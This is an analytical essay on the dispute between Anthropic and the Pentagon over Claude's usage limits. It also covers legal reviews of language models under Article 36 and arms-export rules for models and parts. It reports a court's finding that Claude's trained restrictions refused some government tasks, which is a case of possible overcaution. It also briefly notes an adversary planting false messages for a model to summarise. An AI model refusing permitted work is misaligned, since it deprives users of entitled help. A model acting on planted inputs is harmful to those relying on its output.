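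The government answered that publicly accountable officials must decide how the country fights. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account nobody disputed in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, later filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected to the operational uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

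Whether Anthropic wanted a veto depends partly on what its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025. Michael said in a sworn statement that they told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If so, a commander with minutes to act would have had to wait for a company's permission or break the contract. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, but this is a serious practical objection to it. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei said publicly that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

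A second incident shows why the Pentagon worried about the policy's wording. During an operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the military's use of Claude. In his memorandum to Hegseth, Michael treated the question as a challenge to a use that the terms clearly allowed. The records in the California case don't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or thought the task was wrong. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. That settled the matter for that operation, but a commander planning the next one could still wonder how Anthropic would interpret its terms.

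### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Claude as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

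Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

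Hegseth also announced that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months, so the military could keep using Claude even though it had just called the company a risk.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and legal challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 before Judge Lin in California. It had to challenge the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

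Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read it as a law against hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

The government had also changed its account of the danger. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. After the company produced evidence that it had no access to installed models, the government's lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning that, and noted that many other technology suppliers could do the same. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic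 for criticising the government in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing first. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still use its ordinary procedures to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, it declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, although it called the questions "novel and difficult". The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

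On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The second statute is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. Katsas gave two main reasons for finding such a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the disagreement about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

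| | California, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | The designation under § 3252, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion of Claude under § 4713 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
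| Warning to Anthropic | The government had to give notice beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

The different statutes explain only part of this, because the two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. They described Claude differently too. Lin treated the two disputed limits as contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce, while Katsas considered those terms together with the behaviour that Anthropic trains into the model. Both descriptions can be accurate, since training can lead a model to refuse a task even when the contract allows it and the developer cannot see the request. But such a refusal is evidence of the model's caution, and weak evidence that its developer would sabotage a customer.

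On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those who show no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

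The government had separately appealed against Lin's temporary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the exclusion under § 4713 stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The D.C. ruling did not revive Hegseth's wider ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers conceded no statute authorised.

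### What a usage policy can do without sight or a switch

A usage policy can still influence people who see more than the developer does. Anthropic's partners had agreed to the military terms, so an engineer at a partner who noticed a forbidden use could show a manager the written rule. The partner would then have a reason to refuse the work, but it would have to be willing to confront a customer that may be far more valuable to it than Anthropic is.

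The policy can also give the developer grounds to sue or to withhold the next model if it discovers a breach. Withholding the next model becomes a stronger threat as the old one falls behind, but it is a weak threat against a customer with several good alternatives. Amodei took a softer line and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Detecting a breach is harder. Two years of Pentagon use without a known violation doesn't prove that the military respected the limits, because it could have broken them without Anthropic knowing. The company could ask its partners what was happening, but when one of its executives did, Michael listed the question among his reasons for distrusting the company. Other suppliers will have noticed, and a developer that fears losing a large customer has good reason not to ask such questions.

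Anthropic's policy had its greatest effect before the Pentagon could deploy Claude on new terms. The company refused to sign, which made the government defend its "any lawful use" demand in public and in court. But on the military's networks, Anthropic had no equivalent of the monitoring and account bans that hosted access allows. Before handing over a model, a developer that wants a limit to hold there must settle how anyone will detect a breach.

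### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. But a vendor that doesn't object may have examined the risks and accepted them, or may simply want the business. Hegseth's January order covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any company negotiating a new one could expect the same clause.

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon on the day the government broke with Anthropic. According to a news report that the government filed in the California case, the agreement included a "safety layer", which Amodei described to his staff as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing a major customer, so his description is poor evidence of what the agreement achieved.

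OpenAI's control depends largely on who operates such a layer. If the military ran both the model and the filter on a closed network, OpenAI might be in no better position than Anthropic was when it could not read the risk scores. If OpenAI hosted the model itself, it could have more control under a contract with few written restrictions than under a strict policy on a network it cannot access.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its competitors had a more direct interest in the outcome than their employees did, because they could expect to win some of the lost business by accepting the clause that Anthropic had refused.

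## Must a general-purpose model be reviewed as part of a weapon?

Anthropic could not see what the US military did with Claude on closed networks, so any legal check on those uses had to come from the military itself. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances.

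States have a duty to review an item while they are studying or developing it, and again when they buy it or bring it into service. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that an early study needs only a light review, which should become more intensive as development proceeds. Reviewers consider the item's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They check whether that use complies with all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

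More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. Two of those, the United States and Israel, never joined the treaty. The true number may be higher, because states tend to keep their reviews secret.

Countries that review weapons do so in different ways. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes nine national procedures, based on a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Belgium has a six-member commission, including a military doctor, and the chief of defence usually follows its advice. The Netherlands has had a commission since 1978, and it has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. A review is therefore more likely to produce instructions for use than a ban.

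The United States reviews "weapons or weapon systems" under its own policy. It does not accept that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the duty to review also follows from every state's obligation to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. Buchan partly agrees, but he thinks this obligation only requires a state to check anything new against the law of armed conflict before its army fields it, not to check it against other law or to review it during study and development.

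Even if the Pentagon did submit a language model for review, its standard questions would fit the model poorly. In its reply to the SIPRI questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) said it asks three things about a weapon: is it indiscriminate by nature, does a specific rule of law ban weapons of its kind, and is the way it is meant to be used calculated to cause superfluous injury? A model that ranks targets does not itself injure anyone, and no treaty bans it. The danger is that it will list the wrong house as a target, but the department says targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful. Its lawyers would consider the targeting rules if they had a specific plan for using the model, so whether the review addresses this danger depends largely on whether anyone gives them such a plan.

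### Four tests for what counts

The treaty does not define weapons, means or methods of warfare. States and scholars have filled the gap with several contribution tests, and four of them give a good idea of the range. They run roughly from narrowest to broadest:

- **The US Army's test.** The Army's 1979 regulation defines a weapon system as the weapon and the components it needs to operate, but only components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect on individuals or property".
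- **The Dutch-Swiss test.** In a 2017 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the Netherlands and Switzerland included equipment that forms an "integral element" of a weapon. Their example is a targeting sensor installed as part of a missile system.
- **McClelland's test.** Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, wrote in 2003 that means of warfare include equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it.
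- **Klonowska's test.** Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, proposes a review for any item that meets four conditions together. It poses a challenge to the application of the law of armed conflict, it is integral to military decision-making, it has a significant impact on operations, and it contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

The Army reissued its regulation in 2019 as *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems*, which also covers products bought off the shelf. Buchan still quotes the 1979 definition. The other US services used different definitions when the department replied to SIPRI in 2017. The Navy's definition is not limited to components that do the damage, though it excludes ships and aircraft, and the Air Force also reviewed "cyber capabilities". A model built to break into enemy networks might therefore be reviewed when a target-ranking model would not be.

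In a shorter account for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Klonowska explains what makes an item's impact significant by comparing a video feed, which only displays information, with target-recognition software, which interprets or filters information before a person sees it and so can change what the person decides.

Klonowska's test is the broadest for software, but not for all equipment. Reviewers who follow McClelland can include a mine-clearing vehicle because it opens the way for an attack. The vehicle would probably fail Klonowska's second condition because it plays no part in anyone's decisions. Unlike McClelland's definition, Germany's also covers equipment that directly influences defensive capabilities.

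### One model, three jobs

Suppose an army installs one language model on its closed network and gives it three jobs. Each morning, it condenses several hundred intelligence reports into a short brief. It ranks buildings as possible targets, and officers decide which ones to strike. It also drafts orders for fuel, spare parts and ammunition.

None of these jobs meets the US Army's test. When a bomb hits a building on the ranked list, the bomb has a direct damaging effect, but the list does not. Under this test, lawyers would have to review the bomb but not the software used to choose the target.

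The result of the Dutch-Swiss test depends on how closely the ranking is connected to the weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming missile to intercepting it. A ranking that went straight to a missile battery would be part of such a chain. If officers study the ranking and choose from it, the model is harder to describe as an integral element of any particular missile.

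Ranking targets meets McClelland's test, because an army that can find more targets can attack more of them. The logistics orders also affect its ability to attack, since guns need shells, but only through many other steps, so the word "direct" excludes them. They fail the first condition of Klonowska's test too. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, think a system that optimises supply chains is unlikely to engage any rule of that law.

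The intelligence brief is the hardest case. One report might mention that a family moved into a suspected command post on Tuesday, and the model might leave that sentence out of the brief. An officer relying on the brief then approves a strike on Wednesday. Under McClelland's test, a lawyer could argue that the brief affected the attack only indirectly, because an officer read it and made a separate decision. Klonowska designed her test to include such indirect effects. But if the brief covered only the enemy's domestic politics and nobody used it to choose or clear targets, it would not meet her conditions either.

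| Test | Summarising intelligence | Ranking targets | Drafting logistics orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army: direct injuring or damaging effect | No review | No review | No review |
| Dutch-Swiss: integral element of a weapon | No review | Review if the ranking feeds the weapon without a separate human decision | No review |
| McClelland: direct impact on offensive capability | Arguable if the summaries inform targeting | Review | No review |
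| Klonowska: four conditions together | Review if officers rely on the summaries for targeting | Review | No review |

Whenever a review is required, the reviewers would examine the model in the setting where it is used, along with its prompts, its data and the officers who check its output. A state could therefore have to review a model used in its targeting cell but be able to use an identical copy in its supply depot without a review.

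### Why Lavender and Gospel count

Israel's military used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, including low-ranking members. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. According to the press reports Buchan cites, analysts check the suggestions and senior intelligence officers choose the targets. If a target is a person Lavender marked, other officers then decide when and how to attack.

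Buchan concludes that both systems are means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions, because they help identify enemy forces and structures and so directly affect Israel's ability to attack. Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* cites reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. If so, the software mostly chose the targets. But Buchan's argument would hold however long analysts spent on each name, because the list would still give the army targets it might never have found otherwise.

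Sari and Evans reach the opposite conclusion about a fictional British system that recommends strikes to a commander. They start from a different rule, which requires commanders to choose means and methods of attack that minimize civilian harm. In their view, means of attack are weapons and the equipment a weapon needs to work as intended. They argue that software that informs a commander's decision, like a computer used to prepare briefing slides, is neither a means nor a method of attack. They would accept that a system was a method of attack if it nominated targets and other units struck them without any further decision.

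Sari and Evans then apply this reasoning to Article 36, which is questionable because Article 36 covers means of warfare, and warfare includes much besides attacks. McClelland's definition can include a mine-clearing vehicle, for example, even though no weapon needs one to work. Sari and Evans say that a decision-support system that nominates targets will almost certainly raise legal questions, and that a commander who relies on it without good reason may break the law. But on their view, Article 36 would not require anyone to examine the system before the commander used it.

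### Maps, spreadsheets and briefing slides

If informing a targeting decision is enough to require a legal review, an army might seem to need one for its maps, spreadsheets and email. Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps ships and aircraft navigate. But he also relies on another SIPRI report, under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Officers use digital maps to plan strikes, so this criterion does not clearly exclude mapping software.

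Klonowska's contrast between displaying and interpreting information gives a better reason. A map shows a bunker and the hospital beside it, and the officer makes the choice. A spreadsheet sorts buildings by whichever column the officer selects, and anyone can check the result. If the officer asks a language model to rank the same buildings by military value, the ranking depends on how the model interprets "military value", and the model may treat two similar buildings differently. Preparing briefing slides is office work when an officer does it, but it is closer to targeting when a model selects which of 40 reports the commander will see.

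This would still leave a lot of software to review, now that ordinary office programs come with AI assistants. Sari and Evans describe the British legal team that conducts these reviews as already stretched. With hundreds more to do, it might have to treat most reviews as a formality. Germany limits the number of reviews by considering systems with both civilian and military uses only if their intended use clearly contributes to warfare, and it decides case by case.

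The German approach works well when an army buys a model for its targeting staff, but less well for a chat assistant that everyone in the army can use. The assistant may be intended for office work, but an officer could paste in a list of suspected command posts and ask which to hit first. Nobody would have submitted that use for review, because nobody planned it. An army could close this gap by barring targeting staff from using a general assistant on target files until lawyers have reviewed that use.

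### What a reviewer needs from the developer

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that German reviewers should normally receive documents that include a complete technical description of the item, its intended use, actual effects, and reliability, and the risks that remain when people use it as intended. According to the Department of Defense, the US Navy's lawyers also expect a list of all the parts and a comparison of the weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons already reviewed.

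The maker of a missile can provide most of this. With a target-ranking tool, several parties each hold part of the information. The developer knows what data it trained the model on, how the model performed in tests and what mistakes it tends to make. The integrator knows the prompts and how the retrieval software selects documents, while the army knows how quickly its officers will have to work. A reviewer might ask how often the model confuses two people whose names are spelled the same in English. The developer may never have measured that on intelligence reports, and could not without examples the army keeps secret.

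Buchan quotes Red Cross guidance that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review rather than rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state. The buyer may also combine the product with weapons or tactics that its maker never considered.

Even a fully cooperative developer could not answer every question, because its engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Buchan warns that if a system distinguishes well between soldiers and civilians in tests, but nobody can explain how, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". That warning is too strong if the tests were large and closely resembled the battlefield, since people rely on many things they have tested but cannot fully explain. But armies seldom have such tests. Sari and Evans expect training data on real combat to be limited, and enemies change their behaviour to defeat the software.

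Buchan also worries about systems that keep learning after deployment. This matters less for a language model whose weights stay fixed until someone replaces them. Deliberate manipulation is a greater concern. In Buchan's example, an enemy alters the look of a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. An enemy who knew that a language model was reading intercepted messages might plant false ones for it to summarise.

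If the developer cannot settle these doubts, Buchan would have reviewers impose strict conditions, such as direct human control at all times, or refuse approval. Sari and Evans point out, however, that human control may require officers to gather and reassess the intelligence themselves if they cannot tell how a system reached a recommendation. The army would then lose much of the speed it bought the system for. Letting the software verify targets on its own would require someone to turn the law's standards into numbers, and lawyers do not agree on whether a "high" level of certainty means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

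Secrecy makes it harder for the developer and the army to share information. The developer may regard its training methods as trade secrets, and the army will classify its operations. In Belgium and the Netherlands, only officials who need to know can read the reviews. The US Department of Defense says its reviews may contain trade secrets and classified information, and that it generally does not publish them. As a result, reviewers might find a dangerous flaw in a model and never tell the company that could fix it. Independent experts also have little chance to check whether a review was thorough.

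### When a changed system is new

Article 36 applies only to *new* weapons, means and methods, and AI systems change constantly. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes new when someone makes a material change to it. An army needs another review if it modifies its network defence software to pursue attackers into their own networks, but not if it makes a drone lighter to save fuel.

States and experts set different thresholds for when a changed weapon needs a new legal review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, Lieber Institute, 2025) borrows a standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that standard, "significant changes" require a new review, but "minor changes" that leave the operational effects the same do not. Britain's stated policy is stricter and requires a further review after any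 change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Under the US Army's rule, the original legal opinion no longer holds when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

None of these standards depends on how much code has changed, which is fortunate because a small edit to a language-model system can have large effects. Suppose a target-ranking tool is prompted to list buildings where fighters have met. If someone adds "or where their relatives live" to the prompt, the tool will also list family homes, even though the model's weights haven't changed. That edit is plainly a material change, but one that only put the same list in alphabetical order would not be.

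A new data source can matter just as much. Adding mobile-phone locations might help the tool find fighters, but it might also link those fighters to everyone in their block of flats. If the data covers the whole population, reviewers may also have to consider the right to privacy.

A model update is harder to judge, because it can change many behaviours at once without changing the tool's purpose. The army could run the old and new versions on the same cases with known answers. If the old version wrongly nominates 4 of 1,000 civilian buildings and the new one 20, the army should suspend the update and send it back for review. It should also compare the errors by type, since a new version might make fewer mistakes overall but more about hospitals. The Pentagon already compares the answers of each new Claude model with earlier results, so it has some of the evidence this check would need.

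Whether to review an unchanged model for a new use is the easiest question to decide, though perhaps the easiest to overlook. Vestner and Borgesano say that software made for civilian purposes should undergo a review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. Buchan likewise says that a state developing surveillance software for its police must review the software once the state decides it would be useful in war. By the same reasoning, an army that uses a model to draft supply orders should review it before using it to rank targets, even if the model has not changed.

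In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers McKee and Colclough ask how legal reviews could keep up with changes to weapons during a war. They discuss an exercise scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Soldiers might need to update the software within hours, but the Army's central legal office conducts the reviews. McKee and Colclough suggest approving a base system centrally and letting military lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications. They leave open when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics should require another review.

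Their proposal would work better for prompts and data sources than for new models. A lawyer close to the fighting can see that a prompt now includes relatives' homes, but would struggle to judge a new general-purpose model without results from the developer and a technical team.

### The argument over testing in 2026

Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a professor of international law, argue that nobody is testing language models properly for targeting. Developers mostly decide for themselves which safety tests to run. Shoker and Dorsey say the tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. These tests usually measure a model under controlled conditions, which reveals little about what happens when an exhausted officer has seconds to accept or reject its suggestion.

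They would test the model together with its data and screens, the officers, the chain of command and the speed at which they all work. Speed may matter most. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Checking that many would take officers about 167 working hours a day at ten minutes per target, but less than six hours at 20 seconds per target. The model's error rate could be the same either way, but officers would catch far fewer of its errors if they spent only 20 seconds on each target.

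Shoker and Dorsey also state that language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran. As with Claude, the public evidence for this claim comes mainly from journalism. Their case for testing does not depend on it, because the Pentagon's strategy calls for using leading models on the battlefield.

A legal reviewer needs to know how often a trained officer using the model would approve an unlawful strike. Anthropic's 2026 tests of models' targeting skills instead measure how much a model could help someone who wanted to attack.

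A developer could fairly reply that it cannot run that test because it doesn't have the army's data, officers or secret procedures. Shoker and Dorsey largely accept this. They place the burden on states to prove before deployment that they can use these systems lawfully, and they expect companies to provide the information states need to do so.

But the state may be losing the people who could do this work. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says that an AI assistant the centre developed cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That figure does not measure whether the faster check found the same schools and hospitals.

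Supporters of AI targeting argue that better intelligence and more precise strikes protect civilians. Shoker and Dorsey respond that the monitoring group Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the war's first 40 days. That count measures the scale of the harm, but not whether the software increased or reduced it, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died without the software. Tests before deployment, with and without the model, would give either side better evidence.

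### Why developers have no review duty of their own

Article 36 binds states, not companies. Sari and Evans explain that the duty to review may apply when a government funds or otherwise supports a company's work on a new weapon, but not when the company develops one independently. If Britain paid a developer to adapt a model for ranking targets, British officials might have to review the project from the start. If the developer did the same work at its own expense, nobody would have to review it until a state considered buying it, and the duty would then fall on that state.

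Other rules can still apply to the company. Its staff could face prosecution for helping to commit a war crime, and it may need an export licence. Sari and Evans also mention the Montreux Document, a non-binding statement on private military and security companies that almost 60 states support. They suggest that, read broadly, it might cover firms whose language models power military systems such as Maven. None of these rules requires a developer to carry out a legal review before offering a model for sale.

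Sari and Evans see practical problems with this. The engineers who understand the system work for companies, while the lawyers who interpret the state's obligations work for the government. If they first meet when the product is nearly finished, a serious legal problem can lead to either an expensive redesign or pressure to interpret the law generously. Most British AI firms are small, and many have no in-house lawyer. Larger firms may promise more, but Sari and Evans note that Palantir accepts responsibility only for ensuring that its products are "informed" by its customers' legal obligations, which is weaker than promising that the products comply with them.

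They want the British Ministry of Defence to set out what the law requires of particular systems and to advise companies early. The ministry's main directive on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and it tells companies to get their own legal advice. That is reasonable for a company's own obligations but less so for Britain's obligations under the law of armed conflict, because only the government can decide how Britain interprets them.

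This approach suits a firm that builds targeting software better than it suits the developer of a general-purpose model, which may have millions of other customers and no military product in mind. Such a developer could hardly design its model around one country's reading of the rules on targeting, but it could tell a military buyer how it trained and tested the model, report known failures and give notice of changes in new versions. The buyer would be wise to put those duties in the contract before installing the model, because Article 36 gives the buyer's reviewers no power to demand anything from the developer afterwards.

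## When do arms-export rules reach a part or a piece of software?

Unlike Article 36, export law puts duties on suppliers themselves. A company needs a government licence to send weapons, or certain parts and software for them, abroad, and it can face fines or prosecution if it ships without one. Since a weapon can contain thousands of parts from many suppliers, lawmakers have had to decide which parts need a licence.

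Arms-export rules use two kinds of test. A design test looks at what the maker built the item for, and a use test looks at what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. Most design tests don't cover an ordinary language model, because nobody built it for a weapon, but a use test can still apply to it.

### The design test: "specially designed"

The United States has two main sets of export regulations. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover "defense articles" on the US Munitions List, such as missiles and fire-control equipment. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover less sensitive military items and goods with both civilian and military uses. Many entries in both sets extend to items "specially designed" for a particular purpose. In 2013, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a largely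 common definition of that phrase for both sets.

The definition works in two steps, which officials call "catch" and "release". eCFR's *Specially designed*, from the US government's online code of regulations, gives the ITAR version. The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for a performance level or function described on the list. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a defense article. That second catch is very wide, so the next step releases a part or piece of software if any one of these is true:

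- Officials have formally determined that it belongs under the EAR.
- It is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or similar small item.
- It matches, in function, performance, form and fit, something used in a product that has gone into production and is not on the Munitions List.
- Its maker developed it knowing that it would be for use with both Munitions List items and other products.
- Its maker developed it as a general-purpose item, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

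The first step covers a standard bolt that holds a missile's fin in place, because the bolt is a part for use in a missile, but the release for fasteners then exempts it. That release applies "regardless of form or fit", so it would exempt even a bolt with a unique shape.

A heat-seeking sensor for the same missile remains controlled because it is not a fastener, no civilian product uses an equivalent, and its maker developed it only for that missile. If the maker had developed it for both missiles and mapping drones, the fourth release could apply, but the maker would have to prove that intent. The last two releases require documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans, patent applications or contracts.

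A general-purpose language model should qualify for the fifth release. If its developer knew that armies would build it into weapons and that other customers would build it into ordinary products, the fourth could apply instead. Knowing about military use therefore does little to weaken the developer's claim to a release, as long as the developer also had civilian uses in mind and kept records of them.

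Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a copy of the model, training it further on past strikes so that it can pick aim points for a fire-control system on the Munitions List. The copy is software for use with a defense article, and the contractor developed it for that purpose alone, so the last two releases no longer apply. The contractor's decision to pay for fine-tuning also weakens any argument that the ordinary model does the job equally well. Whoever exports the copy must get a licence, so the original developer needs one only if it did the fine-tuning and exported the result itself.

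The answer is less clear if officers run the fine-tuned copy on an ordinary laptop to rank buildings as targets. The definition matters only where a list entry uses it, so a lawyer would have to find an entry that describes such a tool or the equipment it works with.

The buyer's plans matter much less. Under an ITAR note that CustomsMobile reproduces, an item's intended military or civilian use after export does not by itself determine whether the regulations apply. The untouched model does not become a defense article just because an army buys it for targeting, and an exporter still needs a licence to sell the targeting copy to a university for research.

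### The use test: what the exporter knows

"Catch-all" rules can require a licence for an item that is on no control list, if the exporter knows of a dangerous use or the government has told it of one. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, covers use in weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them, and "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo. Military end-use mainly means building the item into listed military equipment or using it to produce such equipment. An exporter needs a licence once the authorities have told it of any of these uses. If the exporter finds out itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

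The US military end-use rule, section 744.21 of the EAR, defines military use more broadly, to include supporting the operation of military equipment. It can also apply to a sale simply because the buyer is a military organisation. But it covers only certain countries, including China and Russia, and for some of them only certain items.

If a European developer installed a model at the army headquarters of an embargoed state, and officers used it on a laptop to rank targets, the developer could argue that nobody had built the model into military equipment. The American wording makes that argument harder. Neither rule would apply if the army's country were outside its scope, even if the exporter knew the army planned to use the model unlawfully.

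Article 5 of the EU regulation has a separate catch-all for unlisted surveillance items intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. It applies even without an embargo, but only to items specially designed for covert surveillance. An integrator's tool for compiling dossiers might therefore qualify, but the general-purpose model inside it would not.

An exporter cannot avoid these rules by refusing to look. Under the eCFR text, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". The EAR's general definition is almost identical. A developer that read a customer's system prompt and found instructions for aiming artillery would meet this standard. Knowing only that some customer, among millions, is probably an army is much weaker evidence about any particular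 export. Whether zero data retention suggests wilful avoidance depends on the circumstances. A developer has a good answer to that charge if it agreed to zero retention to protect a bank's files, but not if it offered it to a customer its staff already suspected.

BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", signs that a purchase may have an improper purpose. For example, a buyer might refuse to say what a product is for, or order something that doesn't fit its business. Without a red flag, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask questions, and if the answers don't resolve the suspicion, it should hold off on the sale or apply for a licence.

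BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, extended this approach to cloud companies. If a company helped to train a model with controlled weights for a customer outside a list of favoured countries, it was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the company had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to apply. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule. The idea still suits model supply well. A developer need not investigate every integrator, but it could reasonably be required to question one whose requests look like targeting work.

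### Fighter-jet parts in a shared pool

Use tests are hard to apply when the exporter cannot tell who will receive an item. This problem reached the courts over parts for the F-35, a fighter jet that eight countries build together and Israel buys.

Britain makes ejection seats, tail sections and other parts for the F-35 fighter jet. Some go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and others to a Global Spares Pool that supplies every country flying the aircraft, including Israel. Under British policy, the government refuses an export licence if there is a clear risk that someone might use the items to commit or facilitate a serious violation of the law of armed conflict. In September 2024, it concluded that exports for Israel's operations in Gaza posed such a risk and suspended about 30 licences. It exempted F-35 parts unless it could tell they were going to Israel.

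Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025) recounts that officials had advised that they generally could not tell who would receive a part from the pool. The Defence Secretary added that Britain could not cut off Israel's share without disrupting the whole programme, which he considered vital to NATO.

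The two High Court judges refused permission for the challenge in June 2025. They accepted that some British parts would reach Israel, and they did not hold that an untraceable part contributes too little to count. In their view, the government's real decision was to stay in the F-35 programme, and that choice had to be made by ministers accountable to Parliament. They called the issue "a matter for the executive" (Johnson, 2025, *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*).

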